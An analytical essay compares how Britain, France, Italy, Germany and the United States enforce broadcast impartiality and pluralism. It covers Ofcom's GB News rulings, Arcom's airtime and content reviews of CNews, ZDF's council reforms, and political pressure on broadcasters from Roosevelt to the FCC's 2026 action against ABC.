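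The judge rejected this argument because GB News should have made other arrangements when the Labour programme fell through. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) quotes her as saying, "There was no plan B." The FCC gave KKHI a similar answer in 1980, when the station pointed out that its opponents had never sent a tape. A channel that depends on another party's cooperation takes a risk, which GB News could have avoided by letting Dixon ask follow-up questions or by inviting critics on afterwards.

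According to the court's press summary, quoted in The London Economic's *Cough up! High Court tells GB News to pay £100,000 fine* (2026), Ofcom had properly weighed the approaching election, the high-profile platform for the prime minister, and the lack of sufficient alternative views in that programme or any follow-up. The court dismissed the challenge to the breach finding and refused permission to challenge the fine. Judges decide for themselves what a rule means, as in the Rees-Mogg case, but this dispute was about how Ofcom had applied a clear rule to the facts, where judges ask only whether the regulator acted lawfully.

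Ofcom said the judgment "unequivocally" backed its findings. GB News is considering an appeal and plans to bring the format back in 2027. The ruling came almost 34 months after the broadcast, by which time Sunak had lost the election and Britain had changed prime minister twice. The fine is also small, at less than 0.1% of the losses that the channel's two main backers have covered. *GB News seems to have become Reform TV* (Rusbridger, 2026) puts those losses at well over £100 million.

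### The charge of leniency

Two of Ofcom's harshest critics, Stewart Purvis and Chris Banatvala, used to work there. Purvis, a former chief executive of the news producer ITN, was its partner for content and standards. Banatvala was its founding director of standards and drafted the first Broadcasting Code. They analysed a week of GB News evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day. In their view, Ofcom lets politicians present what are in effect news programmes by classifying them as current affairs.

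The count is good evidence that the label matters more than the subject, but it doesn't measure balance, because a discussion programme can cover the day's news and still air every side. Steven Barnett, a professor who advises Parliament on broadcasting, goes further in his November 2026 essay, calling the distinction "entirely contrived" and saying the regulator invented it with no basis in law. That is unfair to Ofcom in one respect. In the Rees-Mogg case, Ofcom argued that the news rules should apply to news in any programme, but it lost, and the court drew the sharp line between the two categories. The 2003 Act also uses both terms when it sets quotas for public service channels, though sections 319 and 320 don't separate them. Ofcom can fairly be blamed for deciding not to rewrite Rule 5.3 after the ruling, when it had the power to do so.

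Barnett is on stronger ground with section 320, which covers political controversy in every kind of programme. Calling a show current affairs therefore takes it outside Rule 5.3 but doesn't remove the duty to be impartial, which he complains Ofcom doesn't enforce. He also cites a Demos survey of 37 European media regulators, in which Iceland and Malta were the only countries besides Britain to identify serving politicians presenting news or current affairs.

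Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the Guardian, recruited 20 experienced journalists to review 15 hours of prime-time GB News for the magazine The New World, with two reviewers for each programme. They reported numerous breaches of impartiality, frequent disregard for accuracy, and a choice of guests and issues that leaned heavily to the right. They also found that the framing of news overlapped with the agenda of Reform UK, whose leader, Nigel Farage, hosts a show on the channel. Rusbridger reports that Farage earned £585,000 from GB News in his first 18 months as an MP.

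Having two reviewers reduces the influence of any one person's taste, but both were journalists judging a channel already accused of bias. Also, 15 hours of one channel can't show how it compares with others. GB News told Press Gazette that the magazine was partisan and had shared few details in advance. The channel said it "understands and complies with its regulatory duties".

Part of what the reviewers objected to may not break the Code. Rules 5.5, 5.11 and 5.12 govern how a channel treats a controversial matter once it has chosen to cover it. A channel could lead with illegal immigration every night and still comply by including a capable critic each time, although the choice of subject would shape what viewers thought was important. Ranking systems choose subjects for every user, so a duty modelled on due impartiality would miss much of their influence.

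The fall in published decisions is harder to dismiss. Banatvala's *GB News Scandal* reports that Ofcom published 142 editorial decisions in 2019 and 36 in 2025, although it receives tens of thousands of complaints a year. These decisions cover every part of the Code, and the fall may mean that broadcasters broke fewer rules. But he found a steeper fall in decisions on a separate category, complaints from people who say a programme treated them unfairly or invaded their privacy. The number of those complaints stayed broadly stable, while published decisions on them fell from an average of 37 a year to three.

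Banatvala's strongest example is GB News's interview with President Trump in November 2025. Trump called climate change a hoax and said that British forces had been deployed on the streets, and the interviewer didn't challenge either claim. Ofcom didn't investigate or clearly explain why. Banatvala contrasts this with the BBC, which Ofcom had criticised over an interview with the climate sceptic Nigel Lawson, and suspects a two-tier system in which public service broadcasters face stricter standards. Two cases can't prove this, and outsiders can't test it properly because Ofcom rarely gives reasons for rejecting a complaint.

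### Ofcom and ministers respond

Ofcom's main defence is freedom of expression. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told a House of Commons committee in October 2026 that the regulator also has a duty to protect free speech, "so there is a balancing act". Barnett replies that the RT ruling settled the matter, since Article 10 leaves room for impartiality rules. The ruling did establish that Ofcom may enforce those rules, but not how one-sided a programme must be to justify a finding against it, so Ofcom still has to weigh the broadcaster's rights in each case.

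Cheshire gave a weaker answer at the same hearing when he encouraged Purvis and Rusbridger to start "a left-wing version of GB News". His suggestion resembles President Reagan's 1987 position that varied debate across all media makes balance within each outlet unnecessary. Parliament chose the opposite approach in section 320, which places the duty on each service, so Ofcom would also have grounds to investigate a left-wing channel with the same habits.

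Ministers have mostly answered that Ofcom is independent. One confirmed, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Broadcasting* (2026), that the culture department didn't respond to the consultation on Rule 5.3. When an MP raised The New World's findings in the Commons, the prime minister called it "a matter for Ofcom", according to Ball, who writes for the magazine. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, sounded less content in March 2026, when she warned of a "dangerous blurring" of fact and polemic. By October, the government was "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters, according to Mortimer's *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (2026), but it had not announced a measure by mid-November.

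### Challenging a refusal to investigate

A channel that Ofcom punishes has a published decision to challenge in court and a strong reason to do so. Viewers whose complaints Ofcom rejects usually have neither, so the courts have spent more time on whether Ofcom has done too much than on whether it has done too little. Banatvala says some people suspect that Ofcom learned caution from its 2025 defeat. If it did, court review has made it more careful about doing too much, but not about doing too little.

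A pending case could change that. Good Law Project, a campaign group, complained about 11 programmes on TalkTV, another opinion-led channel, which it accuses of broadcasting hatred of transgender people. Ofcom refused to investigate. Good Law Project's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026) challenges how the regulator reads its Code, including what counts as a "major" matter under Rules 5.11 and 5.12. The definition matters because a channel can balance its coverage of a matter that isn't major across a series of programmes.

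Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 a judge allowed three of the group's four grounds to proceed. They concern harmful or offensive material, the alleged misrepresentation of a Supreme Court ruling, and presenters who repeat their views without enough opposition. Permission means only that the grounds are arguable. This case concerns whether British complainants can make a regulator reconsider a programme it has declined to examine. It differs from the WLBT ruling of 1966, which let American viewers contest a station's licence renewal.

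## Airtime counting in France and Italy, and civic councils in Germany

Much of Ofcom's difficulty comes from having to judge how firmly a programme challenged a prime minister, or how far a presenter leaned to one side. France and Italy time politicians' speech, so they can settle part of the question by counting. Germany leaves the judgment to councils that supervise its public broadcasters, and regulates who sits on them. Their members are drawn from churches, unions and other associations.

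### How France divides speaking time

France's 1986 broadcasting law requires radio and television stations to send the regulator figures on how long politicians speak in their programmes. Arcom replaced the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA) as the regulator in 2022. Hardly any other European country requires this reporting, according to Rose (2026), *French watchdog orders conservative news channel CNews to comply with pluralism rules*.

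The CSA set the current shares in 2017. According to Tarbes 7's *Le CSA change les règles du temps de parole des partis*, the president and government get a third of politicians' total speaking time. The rest must reflect each party's "representativeness" and its contribution to national debate. Broadcasters judge representativeness using factors such as election results, the number and type of a party's elected members, and opinion polls. The rules don't specify how to weight these factors, so a party's share is open to argument even though the measurement of its speaking time isn't. Arcom checks the totals every quarter and applies separate rules during election campaigns.

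On a hypothetical channel, politicians speak for 30 hours in a quarter. The president and government are due 10 hours. If Party A's results justify 30% of the remaining 20 hours, it is due 6 hours, or 20% of the total. The channel gives everyone the time they are due, but it airs 3.6 of Party A's 6 hours at night, when 50,000 people are watching instead of 500,000.

| Speakers | Hours due | Aired by day | Aired at night | Viewer-hours |
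|---|---|---|---|---|
| President and government | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5.00 million |
| Party A | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.38 million |
| Party B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.50 million |
| All other parties | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.50 million |

Party A has its full 20% of the airtime but only about 10% of the viewer-hours, a rough measure of exposure. Party B was due less time but reaches an audience almost twice as large. Party A's share of daytime speech is 2.4 hours out of 26.4, or about 9%.

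### The night shift

CNews, a rolling news channel owned by the billionaire Vincent Bolloré, did something similar in the autumn of 2021. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that between 1 October and 15 November it aired 82% of the speech by the president, ministers and their colleagues between midnight and 5:59am, along with 53% of the speech by La France insoumise, a left-wing party. In daytime programmes the two groups had 8.6% and 3.7% of the total. The CSA issued CNews a formal notice, an order to comply that is required before any penalty. In January 2023 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the regulator's view that the hour of broadcast matters, though it acknowledged that no law spelled this out.

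In June 2026, Ballard, a deputy of the far-right National Rally, questioned the culture minister about public radio in *Respect du pluralisme sur les antennes de l'audiovisuel public*. According to the Arcom figures he cited for the first quarter of the year, nearly 60% of his party's speaking time on France Inter, and 70% on France Info, fell between midnight and 6am. That left the party with about 9% of daytime political speech on each station.

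Radio France's management blamed a technical error, according to *French State Radio Gives RN a Voice*, a hostile article in The European Conservative that rejects the explanation. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the alerts Arcom had already sent about two quarters of 2025. But Arcom didn't have to settle the motive, because the timings were enough. Electron Libre, a trade publication, notes that Arcom was applying to public radio the principles it had developed in cases against CNews. Because both a Bolloré channel and the state's own stations have broken the rule, at the expense of opposite parties, it is at least hard to dismiss as partisan.

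### What the CNews ruling changed

The count covered only politicians, so Éric Zemmour, then CNews's best-known commentator, could speak on the channel night after night without using up anyone's share. That changed on 8 September 2021, when the CSA reclassified him as a political figure, less than three months before he announced his run for president.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, asked the regulator that November to act against CNews for a lack of variety in its debates. Arcom refused, reasoning that only politicians' airtime could show a breach. On 13 February 2024, the Conseil d'État (2024) held that Arcom had misapplied the 1986 law and gave it six months to reconsider. Arcom had to consider the views of everyone who takes part in a channel's programmes, across its whole output. The judges rejected several of the group's other complaints, including the claim that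 CNews was no longer a news channel because it aired so much debate. They also read Article 10 of the European Convention as protecting variety within each outlet as well as between outlets.

The worry was that officials would now have to label every guest by political tendency. Four organisations wanted roughly that, asking for Arcom to make nine television channels and five radio stations allocate time to each current of thought in proportion to its weight in French society. In July 2025 the court ruled that Arcom must check that there is no "clear and lasting imbalance" overall, but must not classify individual speakers (Conseil d'État, *Pluralism in television and radio*). Arcom (2024) had already set minimum periods for the assessment of a month for news channels and a quarter for other services.

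### One channel, two results

Arcom issued its first formal notice under the new test in June 2026, again to CNews. Its *Decision of 12 June 2026 issuing a formal notice* (2026) explains the method. Staff watched 168 hours of the channel's most popular programmes from March 2025. They divided each programme into topics and noted what views participants expressed in each segment and whether anyone contradicted them.

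Five themes dominated: security, the war in Ukraine, La France insoumise, relations with Algeria, and political life. In more than three-quarters of the segments on each theme, either the panel broadly agreed or a dissenting view remained isolated, and the other panellists sometimes brushed it aside. Many programmes opened with the presenter's own editorial, which set the line for the discussion. CNews replied with an automated tally of more than 550 distinct "ideas/opinions" aired on Ukraine that month. Arcom found the number unsubstantiated, and even an accurate tally would not show a diversity of views, since all 550 could support the same position.

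Arcom also recorded that its check of politicians' speaking time for the first quarter of 2025 had found no significant breach on CNews. So in March 2025 the channel passed the airtime count but failed the review of content, which shows that counting airtime can miss problems with what is broadcast.

The review is a weaker measurement than the count. The three-quarters figure is Arcom's own assessment, and the decision doesn't report whether two people working separately would have coded a segment the same way. The review also doesn't compare CNews with other channels. Such a comparison may become possible, since *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026) announces that Arcom will monitor all four national news channels ahead of the coming elections. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a National Rally deputy has asked Arcom to publish its sampling methods and criteria, which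 seems reasonable.

*Pluralism of Opinions* (Szczepanski, 2026) argues that the shift from timing politicians to evaluating ideas raises questions well beyond one channel. Arcom answers that a channel may have an editorial line and choose its topics. But the single "framework" it objected to on CNews was partly a focus on internal security and immigration, so the distinction between choosing a topic and taking a side is less clear than the regulator suggests. CNews said it would go to court.

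Within weeks Arcom sent the channel another notice, this time over a report and a debate that it found too favourable to Rachida Dati, a candidate in the 2026 municipal elections. According to RTL's *Aucune intention de fermer CNews* (2026), Arcom's president, Martin Ajdari, said he has no intention of closing the channel. Counting airtime also misses favourable treatment, because a minute of friendly questions counts the same as a minute of hostile ones.

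### Italy's equal conditions

Italy's *par condicio* ("equal conditions") law, passed in February 2000, mainly covers election campaigns. Silvio Berlusconi, then leader of the centre-right opposition, owned the three largest private television channels. The law bars national channels from selling political advertising and provides for free slots in which parties air their own messages.

In debate programmes, time goes to parties that already hold seats from the day the election is called until the candidate lists close. After that, every coalition or list standing in constituencies that together have at least a quarter of the voters gets an equal opportunity. This change matters to new parties, which would get very little time under the French criteria. News programmes have no fixed shares, but they must treat the competitors fairly, and presenters may not indicate how people should vote.

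Agcom, Italy's communications regulator, writes the detailed rules for private broadcasters, and a parliamentary committee writes them for RAI, the public broadcaster. Before the 2024 European elections, the governing majority on the committee added a requirement that RAI's programmes keep viewers informed about the government's activities. RAI journalists protested on air that this would let ministers campaign outside the airtime limits.

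Airtime counts can also show how politicians influence public television. In a 2012 article on Berlusconi's Italy, the economists Ruben Durante and Brian Knight measured the slant of newscasts by how much speaking time they gave each side. When the centre-right took over from the centre-left in 2001, news on public television moved to the right. Viewers on the right became more likely to choose the public newscasts, and some on the left switched from the main channel, Rai 1, to Rai 3, where the left kept its influence. This switching offset part of the change in what people saw.

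The shift happened while the *par condicio* law was in force. Some of it would have happened under scrupulous editors too, because a new government makes more news than the opposition. But the contrast with Rai 3, which covered the same government, suggests that control of the channel also mattered.

Airtime percentages also don't show how much political news was broadcast in total. A newscast can drop half of its political coverage and leave every party's share unchanged. *Panem et circenses*, an article in the Italian Political Science Review, analyses transcripts of more than 20,000 hours of television news from the period of Italy's 2011 financial crisis, when Berlusconi was again prime minister. It argues that political influence worked by removing political news.

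### Who sits on a German council

Germany's regional public broadcasters and its national channel ZDF each have a council that is supposed to represent society. The states and the federal government send some members of ZDF's council, called the Television Council, and churches, the Jewish community, unions, employers and other associations send the rest. The council elects the director-general, sets programme guidelines and hears viewers' formal complaints, but it doesn't approve programmes in advance. A smaller Administrative Council oversees the budget and votes on certain senior appointments.

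One of those votes led to the constitutional case. In November 2009 ZDF's director-general wanted to extend the contract of the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. Roland Koch, the Christian Democratic premier of Hesse, led the opposition to him on the Administrative Council. The council split seven to seven, and Brender needed nine votes. Two states, Rhineland-Palatinate and Hamburg, then challenged ZDF's governing treaty.

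In its judgment of 25 March 2014, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the treaty gave the state too much weight. Of the Television Council's 77 members, 34 (44%) were close to the state: 16 came from the states, 3 from the federal government, 12 from political parties and 3 from local authorities. The court limited such members to one third of each supervisory body and its committees. The limit covers ministers, members of parliament, mayors and party delegates, and governments may not have a decisive say in choosing the other members. One judge, Andreas Paulus, partly dissented because he wanted almost no state representatives on these bodies.

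The limit matters because electing a director-general takes three-fifths of all members. When the council had 77 members, that meant 47 votes, so any 31 members could block a candidate, and the state side had 34. The reformed council has 60 members, and the state side's 20 are too few to reach the 25 now needed to block. The parties lost their own seats at ZDF, though some regional councils still include members of state parliaments.

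The cap does not prevent a union or church delegate from belonging to a party. ZDF's council members had long met in two informal "circles of friends", one around each of the big parties, to agree positions before the formal meetings. Governments and parties could therefore still have a good deal of influence without a formal majority.

### Counting and councils compared

Airtime counts give broadcasters much clearer guidance than councils do. A French station can see halfway through the quarter that it has given a party two hours too little airtime, and then put the party on air. A German council applies general programme principles, and an editor can't know in advance how sixty members will interpret them. But counting gives clear guidance only on speech that is timed, and France's rules became much less clear when they were extended to commentators without setting a number for them.

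Counting also takes the regulator little work, since stations log the time themselves. Arcom's review of CNews was slower. The complaint arrived in January 2026, and Arcom issued its decision five months later, about fifteen months after the broadcasts. Councils cost little per member, but part-time members can watch only a small part of what a broadcaster airs, so they depend on complaints and on what management tells them.

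Stations can get round an airtime count by moving speakers to the small hours, inviting sympathetic commentators or covering less politics. Moving speakers to the small hours leaves evidence in the figures the station files. Capturing a council takes longer and works through appointments, but it may leave no evidence once it succeeds. The Brender vote was unusually visible. On manipulation, I'd trust the count more than the council, provided that someone weights the hours by audience.

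Challenges are easier when there is a figure to dispute. A French party can check its airtime total, and the law lets recognised press freedom groups ask Arcom for a formal notice and go to court if it refuses. The process is still slow. Reporters Without Borders waited from November 2021 to July 2024 for a first result, which was a warning about programmes from May 2021. The court also confirmed that Arcom need not give reasons when it declines to issue a notice. Arcom told an Assemblée nationale hearing that formal notices over airtime are very rare.

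German viewers can complain to the council, which then judges the broadcaster it supervises. Since a Federal Administrative Court ruling in October 2025, residents can also challenge the compulsory household fee that pays for public broadcasting by arguing that the programmes are too one-sided to justify it. They will win only if the public broadcasters' output as a whole has grossly failed to be diverse and balanced over a long period, which the court put at two years or more.

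## Political pressure and industry capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests it exists to restrain. In broadcasting, it takes two forms. In industry capture, the regulator protects established companies, usually by keeping competitors out. In political capture, officeholders use the regulator to punish hostile coverage or obtain friendlier coverage. To guard against political capture, Germany's constitutional court capped the share of politicians on ZDF's councils. American safeguards are looser. The president nominates the FCC's five commissioners and picks the chairman, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

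### What each side gets

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of industry capture in 1971. He treated regulation as a product that industries want and politicians supply. Government can do things a company can't do for itself, such as shutting out new competitors or holding back a rival technology, and the industry can offer votes and campaign money in return. The public usually loses because each person has too little at stake to fight. Suppose a rule costs 50 million households $2 a year each and three firms share the gain equally. No household will hire a lawyer over $2, but each firm gains more than $33 million a year and will pay lawyers to defend the rule.

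Political capture has a different motive. Officeholders need favourable coverage, and they can't order a newspaper to provide it. But a broadcaster depends on a licence, and the president chooses who runs the agency that renews it. The president can easily threaten the licence, even if the agency would never carry out the threat.

In Hazlett's account, the 1927 Radio Act protected leading broadcasters from competitors and gave Congress some control over radio. In 1926, a court ruled that the Commerce Department, then led by Herbert Hoover, had no power to assign frequencies. Hoover did not appeal or encourage stations to cooperate voluntarily, and interference spread. According to Moss and Fein, Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the interference grow to push Congress into passing the law Hoover wanted.

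Moss and Fein accept that self-interest may have played some part, but they point to facts that a bargain doesn't explain. The Act barred foreigners from holding licences and limited foreign shareholding in companies that held them. This left fewer possible buyers for a station, which hurt the broadcasters who supposedly wrote the deal. Senator James Couzens of Michigan also objected to letting owners charge extra for the licence when they sold a station. He saw no justification for "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast".

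This evidence makes it hard to believe that lawmakers were simply doing broadcasters a favour. But a law motivated by an honest fear of monopoly can still protect existing companies, and the regulator's later decisions often had that effect.

### Fewer stations, three networks

The Federal Radio Commission tended to favour well-funded stations affiliated with the new national networks over independent ones, and a few powerful stations over many local ones. It also blocked an early attempt to widen the broadcast band. According to Samples and Matzko, Hazlett estimates that the narrow band confined AM radio to 5% of the spectrum it could have used. If so, the regulator had helped create the scarcity that the Supreme Court later cited to justify regulating content.

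Television followed a similar course. The FCC stopped granting new television licences in 1948 while it worked out how to allocate channels, and published its plan in 1952. The plan gave priority to local service by spreading stations over as many towns as possible. Most cities therefore got three or fewer channels on VHF, the band that existing sets could receive. The FCC put many other stations on UHF, which most sets of the time could not pick up. A national network needs a station in nearly every large city, so there was room for only three: NBC, CBS and ABC. DuMont, a fourth network, had proposed a plan with at least four VHF channels in most of the largest markets. It closed in the mid-1950s, and the next fourth network to last was Fox, which began in 1986.

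Cable could have ended the shortage of channels, because one wire carries many. In 1966 the FCC barred cable systems in the 100 largest markets from bringing in distant stations unless they could show at a hearing that this would serve the public interest. The FCC wanted to protect free local television, especially weak UHF stations, but the rule also protected the networks' audiences. The FCC loosened the restriction in 1972 and dropped it in 1980.

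The FCC didn't always side with the networks. In 1941 it adopted rules limiting their control over affiliated stations, and after the Supreme Court upheld those rules in 1943, NBC had to sell one of its two networks, which became ABC. The 1952 plan also followed from a goal that many reformers shared. Stigler's theory predicts the results better than it explains the commissioners' reasons. Still, these decisions connected industry capture to political capture, because they made a television licence more valuable and its holder easier to frighten.

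### Bob Shuler's station

Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister, broadcast on KGEF in Los Angeles to a regular audience of about 600,000. In the late 1920s he attacked local officials over the Julian Petroleum fraud, in which investors had lost at least $100 million. He blamed the district attorney, Asa Keyes, and the city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, for the failed criminal cases, and both had to resign. A court later convicted Keyes of taking a bribe from a company executive. Shuler also accused the mayor, George Cryer, of ties to organised crime, and Cryer chose not to run again in 1929.

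Samples and Matzko describe how these men took revenge. Cryer sued Shuler for defamation and lost. Then KGEF's licence came up for renewal, and the Federal Radio Commission announced a hearing in the autumn of 1930. It had always held such hearings in Washington, but it held this one in Los Angeles, where dozens of Shuler's opponents could testify. It also let the complainant's lawyers question the witnesses, which its own examiner normally did. One of those lawyers was Nix, who had volunteered. Shuler, as the applicant, had to prove that his broadcasts served the public interest.

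The examiner, Ellis Yost, thought Shuler had attacked people on the basis of rumour but still recommended renewing the station's licence. Shuler spoke for only three hours a week, and groups such as the Boy Scouts used another twenty. The commission overruled Yost, and an appeals court upheld its decision in 1932. One reason given was that Shuler had caused "political distrust and civic discord". His exposure of a corrupt district attorney would fit that description. The court did not regard the decision as censorship because nobody had blocked Shuler's broadcasts in advance.

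Shuler was a careless broadcaster. He had been convicted of contempt of court twice, and he insulted Catholics on air. A ruined investor who killed one of the indicted businessmen was carrying a printed copy of a Shuler broadcast. But people could already sue over false accusations, and a jury had rejected Cryer's claim. The licence hearing gave Shuler's enemies a second try, with the burden of proof on him.

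### Roosevelt, Kennedy and Johnson

Newspapers owned about a third of radio stations by 1939, and the share of newspapers supporting Franklin Roosevelt fell from 41% in 1932 to 37% in 1936 and 25% in 1940. In December 1940 Roosevelt asked the FCC's chairman, James Fly, when he planned to hold a hearing on the newspapers' stations. Fly announced one the following March and stopped issuing FM licences to newspapers in the meantime. The FCC never banned newspapers from owning stations, and bills to require a ban had already failed in Congress. But Fly kept the freeze in place for another two and a half years after the hearings ended, which gave Roosevelt some of what he could not get through legislation.

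President Kennedy targeted conservative radio. Carl McIntire, the minister whose seminary later bought WXUR, had a daily programme that grew from two stations in 1956 to more than 460 in 1964. Matzko's Dispatch article *A New Fairness Doctrine Is an Old, Bad Idea* describes the plan that the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther drew up for Attorney General Robert Kennedy. Under the plan, the Internal Revenue Service would audit the broadcasters, whose tax exemptions helped them raise money, and fairness complaints would make stations nervous about carrying them.

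In 1963 the White House secretly organised the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban. Its members listened for broadcasts criticising the treaty Kennedy was negotiating with the Soviet Union, then asked stations for time to reply and threatened to complain to the FCC. When a station in Cullman, Alabama, offered them time only if they paid for it, the committee complained, and the FCC responded with the Cullman ruling. Poorly funded campaigners relied on that ruling for the next two decades.

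The Democratic National Committee expanded the operation for the 1964 election and obtained about 1,700 free broadcasts. It was also behind the complaint that became *Red Lion*. According to Matzko, its staff had paid Fred Cook to write an article attacking right-wing broadcasters, and they told him when Billy James Hargis attacked him on air. The Supreme Court did not know this when it upheld Cook's right to reply.

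Matzko, the main source for this history, opposes reviving the doctrine, and some of his claims go too far. He and Samples write that in the 1960s the FCC enforced its stricter fairness rules only against stations airing conservative programmes, but in 1967 the commission also required stations that ran cigarette advertisements to air anti-smoking messages. The best evidence for a campaign of intimidation is the party's own report after the election, in which the operatives wrote that the free time had mattered less than their success in "inhibiting the political activity of the Right Wing broadcasts".

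The Fairness Doctrine required replies to one-sided programmes, and the 1,700 broadcasts added views that listeners might not have heard. The abuse was using reply requests to make conservative programmes too much trouble to carry. Samples and Matzko say that hundreds of stations dropped such programmes, but it's hard to know how many did so because of fairness complaints, since the tax audits were meant to hurt the same broadcasters.

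### Nixon and the networks

Nixon's staff studied the Kennedy precedent. During the antiwar protests of October 1969, Nixon told aides 21 times to do something about network coverage he considered unfair. One of them, Jeb Magruder, proposed a more organised approach that included monitoring broadcasts and filing official complaints with the FCC. The FCC's new chairman, Dean Burch, had once chaired the Republican National Committee.

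The threat of complaints was often enough. Charles Colson, another aide, visited the heads of the networks and reported that they were "accommodating, cordial and almost apologetic". CBS told him that every administration had asked for better coverage and that Nixon's had been slower to complain than the others. Colson had reason to impress his superiors. Samples and Matzko's claim that the networks stayed submissive for another year rests on accounts like his, not on an analysis of news coverage.

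After the 1972 election, the White House official Clay Whitehead proposed that local stations could lose their licences over bias in the network programmes they aired. He also offered them longer licence terms and better protection against rival applicants. This resembled the bargain that Hazlett finds in the Radio Act. Newspapers and NBC's president attacked the plan, and the administration dropped it.

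The pressure on the Washington Post was more direct. In September 1972, while the paper was investigating the Watergate break-in, Nixon told aides on tape that it would have problems when its television licence came up for renewal. Around the end of the year, groups that included some of his associates challenged the licence renewals of the company's two Florida stations. The company's share price roughly halved. Katharine Graham, the Post's owner, called the threat the most effective one the company faced during Watergate. Samples and Matzko connect her remark to an FCC rule on newspaper ownership of stations, but in her memoir she was writing about the licence challenges. The company kept both licences.

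### The FCC and ABC, 2025 and 2026

On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, FCC staff dismissed three complaints from a conservative legal group about election coverage on stations owned by ABC, CBS and NBC. The staff wrote that the FCC should not be a "free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism". The same day, they rejected a petition that relied mainly on a voting machine company's defamation claims against Fox News to challenge a Fox station's licence.

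Trump's choice as chairman, Brendan Carr, took over on 20 January. Two days later the FCC revived the complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC, saying its staff had acted too soon, but left the Fox petition closed. ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the FCC, presents this as evidence of bias. The comparison is imperfect because the Fox petition was a different kind of case, but the FCC had not decided the complaint against ABC by August 2026.

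In September 2025 the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks on ABC about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the monologue a "concerted effort to lie to the American people", according to the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group. In a podcast interview on 17 September, Carr said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and that there would be more work for the FCC if the companies didn't act on Kimmel. ABC suspended the show that day. Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's approval for a merger, also said it would stop airing the show. The suspension was temporary, and the FCC had not opened a case or issued an order.

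The next change concerned the equal time rule, which exempts news interviews. The FCC had long read that exemption broadly enough to cover *The Tonight Show* and Howard Stern's radio show. On 21 January 2026 its Media Bureau announced that it would no longer presume that late-night and daytime television talk shows qualified. If a show without the exemption gives one of six candidates for an office a ten-minute interview, the other five could ask for fifty minutes between them. The FCC then began investigating ABC's daytime show *The View*, and in May Disney, ABC's parent company, asked the agency to confirm that the show qualified for the exemption.

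Terry and Ugland (2026), in *Unequal Enforcement of the Equal Time Rule*, object to how the FCC applied the change. The FCC addressed its notice to television stations, although the law also covers radio and Stern's show had benefited from the old reading. Talk radio, where conservative hosts dominate, therefore kept its more generous treatment. A narrower exemption is defensible, since a comedy programme is an odd fit for "bona fide" news, but applying it only to the medium whose hosts mock the president is much harder to defend.

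On 28 April 2026, the day after Trump objected to another Kimmel joke, the FCC ordered all eight of ABC's own television stations to apply for licence renewal within thirty days. Their eight-year licences end between December 2028 and August 2031, so the order came 2.5 to 5.2 years early, or 4.2 years on average. ABC says that until that week the FCC had not demanded an early renewal application in more than half a century.

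### The FCC's defence

The FCC's explanation for the order concerned hiring. According to TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*, the agency wrote that it had been investigating ABC's stations for possible violations, including of its ban on discrimination, and that "additional actions are appropriate at this time". The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) sets out the full argument. Carr had opened the inquiry in March 2025, more than a year before the joke. Disney sent its latest answers on 21 April 2026, and FCC staff found them inadequate. A long-standing rule lets the agency call in a renewal application early when it considers this essential to an investigation.

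The FCC also argued that the review harmed nobody, because the stations could stay on the air throughout, even if they lost and went to court, and Carr had said he had not made up his mind. It added that broadcasters receive valuable spectrum free and owe the public something for it. To prove retaliation, ABC would have to show that the order would not have been issued without hostility to its speech.

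The dates fit both accounts, since the order came a week after Disney's answers and a day after Trump's outburst. Events in July make the FCC's version harder to believe. ABC decided not to broadcast a presidential address live on 16 July. During the address, Trump called for ABC and NBC to lose their licences, and Carr then said the FCC would consider ABC's decision in its review, though it had nothing to do with hiring. ABC says it streamed the speech on its online news channel, which it ordinarily wouldn't have done, after weighing the risk of retaliation. ABC is a litigant, but if its account is accurate, the review affected its programming while its stations were still on the air.

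### What the judge stopped and what she did not

ABC sued in August. On 25 November, Loren AliKhan, a federal judge in Washington, granted a preliminary injunction and rejected the FCC's attempt to have the case dismissed (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). She wrote that it was "not a close case" and that ABC was likely to prove retaliation. She also wrote that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders" (Butts, 2026, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*).

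The injunction stops the early renewal proceeding, including any hearing on the eight licences, while the lawsuit continues. ABC had also asked for an order against "any actions, formal or informal" to coerce it through threats. AliKhan refused because the network had not said what those threats might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The injunction therefore does not prevent another podcast interview like the one in September 2025. The FCC says the ruling is wrong on the facts and the law, and Carr plans to appeal.

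Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three sitting commissioners, said the ruling showed that the FCC was a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when challenged. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes her advice to broadcasters to choose "courage over capitulation". She has been right about the courts so far, but ABC needed almost seven months to get the April order blocked, and it had taken Kimmel off the air within a day.

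### How pressure works without penalties

Formal punishment was rare throughout this period. The government closed Shuler's station, but it never adopted Roosevelt's ownership ban or took a licence from the Post, and it has not taken one from ABC. Rowan, writing about the Fairness Doctrine in 1984, thought political abuse had been milder than it could have been. The FCC's own figures support him. It decided only six fairness cases against broadcasters in fiscal 1980, so an administration that wanted to silence its critics was not doing it through rulings.

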